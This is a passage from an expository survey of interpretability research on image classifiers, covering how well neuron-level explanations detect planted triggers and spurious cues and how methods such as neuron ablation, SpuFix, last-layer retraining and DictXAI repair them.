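These graphs may leave out the cause of a mistake. NeurFlow's main test keeps only the selected neurons and measures how much of the network's accuracy remains. A simplified network could pass by answering correctly even where the full network goes wrong, but it would not explain the error. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that, in language models, circuits built by hand and most of those extracted automatically preserved most of the correct behaviour but did not adequately account for the models' errors. Researchers could run the same check on the "bee" graph by keeping only its neurons and counting how many of the flower photographs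 the network still labels "bee".

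## Does finding the neuron help to predict or repair the mistake?

Planting a fault in a network, as in the experiment with coloured digits, also lets researchers measure how often an explanation leads people to the right cause. Repairing the fault is a separate task, since people can find a cue and still fail to remove it.

### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve faults in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with some of the photographs altered or relabelled. Each fault linked a trigger to an unrelated class. For example, the network learned to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

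| Kind of trigger | Example | Training images changed for each trigger | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted in | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Nine methods then generated images meant to reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Four of the methods were versions of feature visualisation. Two of these visualised the output neuron of the affected class, and the other two the ten neurons in the previous layer that contributed most to that class.

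Pictures of the hidden neurons helped less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that most of the ten neurons responded to things unrelated to the trigger.

The way they chose the ten neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on validation photographs and kept the neurons that raised the class score most on average. Suppose a fork neuron has a weight of 2 for "cicada" and an activation of 3 on the 1% of photographs that contain forks, and 0 on the rest. Doubling its activation raises the average score by 0.06. Doubling the activation of a leaf neuron with a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.4 raises the score by 0.2, so the leaf neuron ranks higher even though the fork neuron causes the mistake. Choosing neurons by their effect on misclassified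 photographs would avoid this problem, but someone would have to find the mistakes first.

With the best single method, people identified the right trigger 49% of the time. This method generated patches that make the network choose the wrong class, instead of visualizing neurons. No method worked for the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight to average 49%.

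Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger. Even with this advantage, most of the methods were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the trigger.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest that produced better results. Jieun Yun's team beat the 49% record with an improved patch generator. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. None of the five relied on pictures of single hidden neurons.

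Both entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a normal one. One, TextCAVs, turns a word into a direction in a layer's activity and measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction. It then looks for words that affect the faulty network but not the normal one. The entrants also knew which class each trigger produced. Someone investigating an ordinary classifier may not have a fault-free copy or a list of affected classes. A natural cue may also be weaker than a planted one.

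### When nobody knows what to look for

In the multiple-choice test, people knew that a trigger existed and saw it among the options. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class carried a visual cue, either a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its answer to the cued class more than 85% of the time.

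They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). In half the conditions, they warned participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
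| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores made people slightly less willing to recommend the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores come from TCAV, which measures how a class score changes along a direction for a concept the user has chosen, so the user has to think of the cue before testing it.

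The heatmaps also raised false alarms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, heatmaps from dog classifiers that relied on the tag matched its location with scores of 0.71 to 0.88, while those from classifiers that ignored the tag scored 0.73 to 0.81. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test feature visualisation, which might produce a tag from noise, whereas a heatmap can only highlight a tag that is in the photograph. The closest test of this idea is in *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022), which generated pictures of what whole layers respond to in a given photograph and compared 24 unusual ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones. A network counted as detected if its pictures differed from the normal networks' pictures more than any normal network's did.

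The layer pictures detected all six networks with planted triggers, but only one of the four trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner. Heatmaps made with integrated gradients detected all four of those networks, but only one of the six with triggers. Neither method detected any of the three networks trained without a particular class, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

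Detecting a faulty network also doesn't reveal which images it gets wrong. When Denain and Steinhardt used the layer pictures to tell images with the printed number from those without it, the results were mostly close to chance.

Neuron labels did reflect the effect of blurring faces in training images. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used MILAN to label neurons in 12 networks trained on blurred faces and in matching networks trained on ordinary photographs. They found 142 neurons for human faces in the networks trained on blurred faces and 213 in the others. However, they already knew about the blurring and searched for labels with words such as "face" and "nose". Someone who didn't know about the blurring would have had no reason to count those labels.

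Researchers can also use neurons to find mistakes to test for. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* found that the neurons a ResNet-50 used to recognise an ox included detectors for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers then generated pictures of these cues without an ox. When the pictures showed only one cue, the "ox" score still separated them from pictures of real oxen almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). When they showed all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The neurons therefore revealed a real bias, but no single cue caused much confusion.

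### Switching off neurons that read text

Once researchers know which neurons carry a cue, the quickest repair is to set those neurons' outputs to zero. This needs no retraining, but it affects every class that uses them.

Hernandez and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 that they had deliberately made vulnerable to misleading text. They used ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training photographs each, and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the photographs. In the test photographs, the printed name was random and usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of photographs without the misleading text.

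MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers ranked these 300 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ordinary validation images, then removed them one after another, starting with the smallest reduction. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, to 63.7%. A control that ranked all neurons the same way, ignoring the labels, gained less than 1 point, which indicates that the labels identified neurons that contributed to the mistake.

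The repair recovered 4.9 of the 11.1 points lost to misleading text. This slightly overstates the repair's effect, because the researchers used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop. When they didn't use those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points.

The order of removal may have limited the gain. It protects accuracy on ordinary images, but the validation images came from the training collection, where half the photographs contain the correct class name as text. A neuron that detects those names well would appear to help accuracy on such images and stay in the network. Ranking the neurons on photographs without text would avoid this.

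### Limiting a cue's effect on one class

SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues developed for the spurious features they found in ImageNet, leaves all the neurons working. It changes only how a cue affects the score of one class. They had already divided each class score into contributions α from mixtures of the final neurons, and a person had marked some mixtures as spurious. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the marked ones:

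$$S_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = S_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \text{spurious}} \max(\alpha_l(x),\, 0)$$

Here is an invented example for "hummingbird", where the bird feeder is the spurious cue and the highest score of any other class is always 5:

| Photograph | Feeder's contribution | Everything else | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee on a feeder | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Clear hummingbird at a feeder | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
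| Half-hidden hummingbird at a feeder | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Clear hummingbird, no feeder | −1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The correction fixes the error on the bee, because "hummingbird" no longer has the highest score. The network still labels both clear hummingbirds correctly but no longer recognises the half-hidden one, which it had recognised only with the help of the feeder. A spurious cue is often useful on ordinary photographs, so removing it can reduce accuracy.

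SpuFix partly repaired the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in which Neuhaus and colleagues found the features. It raised the average AUC on photographs that contain the cue but not the object from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by only 0.6%. The network still scored many photographs without the object higher than real examples of the class.

SpuFix also works on networks that nobody has searched for spurious features. For each marked mixture, it finds the direction in the new network's final features that varies most closely with α across the class's training photographs, then removes the positive contribution along that direction. This needs no new labels or retraining, and it reduced reliance on the cues even in vision transformers. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.1% in the other networks.

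### A skin cancer classifier

The SemanticLens paper compared switching off neurons with retraining, using a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. It labelled the network's neurons with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. Some neurons responded to signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to rulers, plasters or reddened skin, and the network relied on several of these.

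In the first repair, the researchers switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. In the second, they used the photographs that most activated the suspect neurons to find training images with rulers, plasters and similar artefacts. They removed these images and retrained the network, pasting artefacts into photographs at random so that the artefacts no longer indicated the diagnosis.

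Switching off the neurons and retraining both improved accuracy on clean photographs, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. When the researchers added artefacts to clean test photographs, retraining made the network much less sensitive to them, while switching off the neurons helped only slightly. With the neurons off, a red tint still lowered accuracy on conditions other than melanoma by more than 20%.

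The effect of the tint is odd because the audit had found that the network used red skin as evidence for "other", not for melanoma, so more redness should have helped with the other conditions. A tint also changes the colour of the lesion itself, so it may have affected neurons for melanoma as well as those for red skin. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, the network that improved on clean photographs was still easy to mislead, so a repair should not be judged by clean accuracy alone.

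### Why switching off neurons often fails

A cue usually affects the output through more neurons than the ones labelled with it. Suppose a ruler in the image adds 4 to the "melanoma" score, a total of 2 through five neurons that respond strongly and a total of 2 through forty that respond weakly. A labelling method based on top-activating images would probably find only the first five, and removing them would leave half of the effect. The ResNet-18 has 300 text neurons, which suggests that a network can spread a single cue widely.

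A removed neuron may also have had a legitimate use. In the ResNet-50 with the ox bias, the neuron for palm trees also mattered for "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks", so removing it to correct "ox" would change those classes too. The risk is greater for polysemantic neurons, several of which SemanticLens found in an ImageNet VGG-16. SpuFix largely avoids this problem because it removes a contribution from only one class score.

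The label may also be wrong. In an example from Bouanani and colleagues, a neuron for spiderwebs has the label "spider". Someone trying to stop the network from recognising spiders by their webs would keep that neuron because of its label.

### Repairs that need no neuron analysis

Retraining the last layer is a simpler alternative. The researcher keeps the convolutional layers fixed and retrains only the final weights, on images in which the cue is equally common in every class. If rulers appear beside melanomas as often as beside harmless moles, a large weight on a ruler neuron no longer improves the predictions, and training tends to reduce it. Training also tends to reduce the weights on neurons that respond to rulers too weakly for any labelling method to find.

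This method requires knowing the cue and having enough balanced images, but not knowing which neurons carry the cue. It also requires that the fixed layers already represent the real object well enough. Examining neurons could still help earlier, as in the melanoma audit, by revealing the cue and the training images that contain it.

Another approach can be used without knowing the cue. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, changed only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In one of their datasets, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in 97.5% of training images but did not predict it in the test images. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on such cues across several datasets and types of network. The method has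 to be part of training from the start, so it can't repair a finished network, and it doesn't show which cues remain.

In the most recent controlled test, *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026), Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues repaired the training data. They first added one of three watermarks to every handwritten six in a training set: a stripe, a dotted line that varied in position, or a small signature. A network could then recognise sixes by the watermark alone.

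Their method, DictXAI, applies dictionary learning to the images themselves instead of to a layer's activity. Each image becomes a sum of a few simple patterns, such as short pen strokes, plus a remainder that the dictionary fails to capture. The test had three steps:

1. Train a small convolutional network on the watermarked digits and calculate how much each pattern contributes to its predictions.
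2. Rank the patterns by how much their contributions overlap with the known position of the watermark, and subtract the highest-ranked ones from the training images.
3. Train again on the cleaned images, and test on digits where the watermark is equally common in every class.

On the stripe, DictXAI at its best setting came within 0.7 percentage points of a network trained on clean data. It matched that network on the dotted line and came within 0.2 points on the signature. To do this, it removed only 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns. Methods that removed square patches or waves instead did no better than the original faulty network on the stripe and the dotted line, apparently because they also damaged the digits.

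Unlike editing a network, cleaning the data also keeps the shortcut out of any network trained on those images later. But Schnake and colleagues gave every method the exact position of the watermark, so they tested repair and not detection. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than photographs, where a palm tree or a patch of red skin is harder to subtract cleanly. The researchers left out methods based on hidden neurons because these have no direct way to remove a concept from an image. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a repair guided by neurons would have worked as well.
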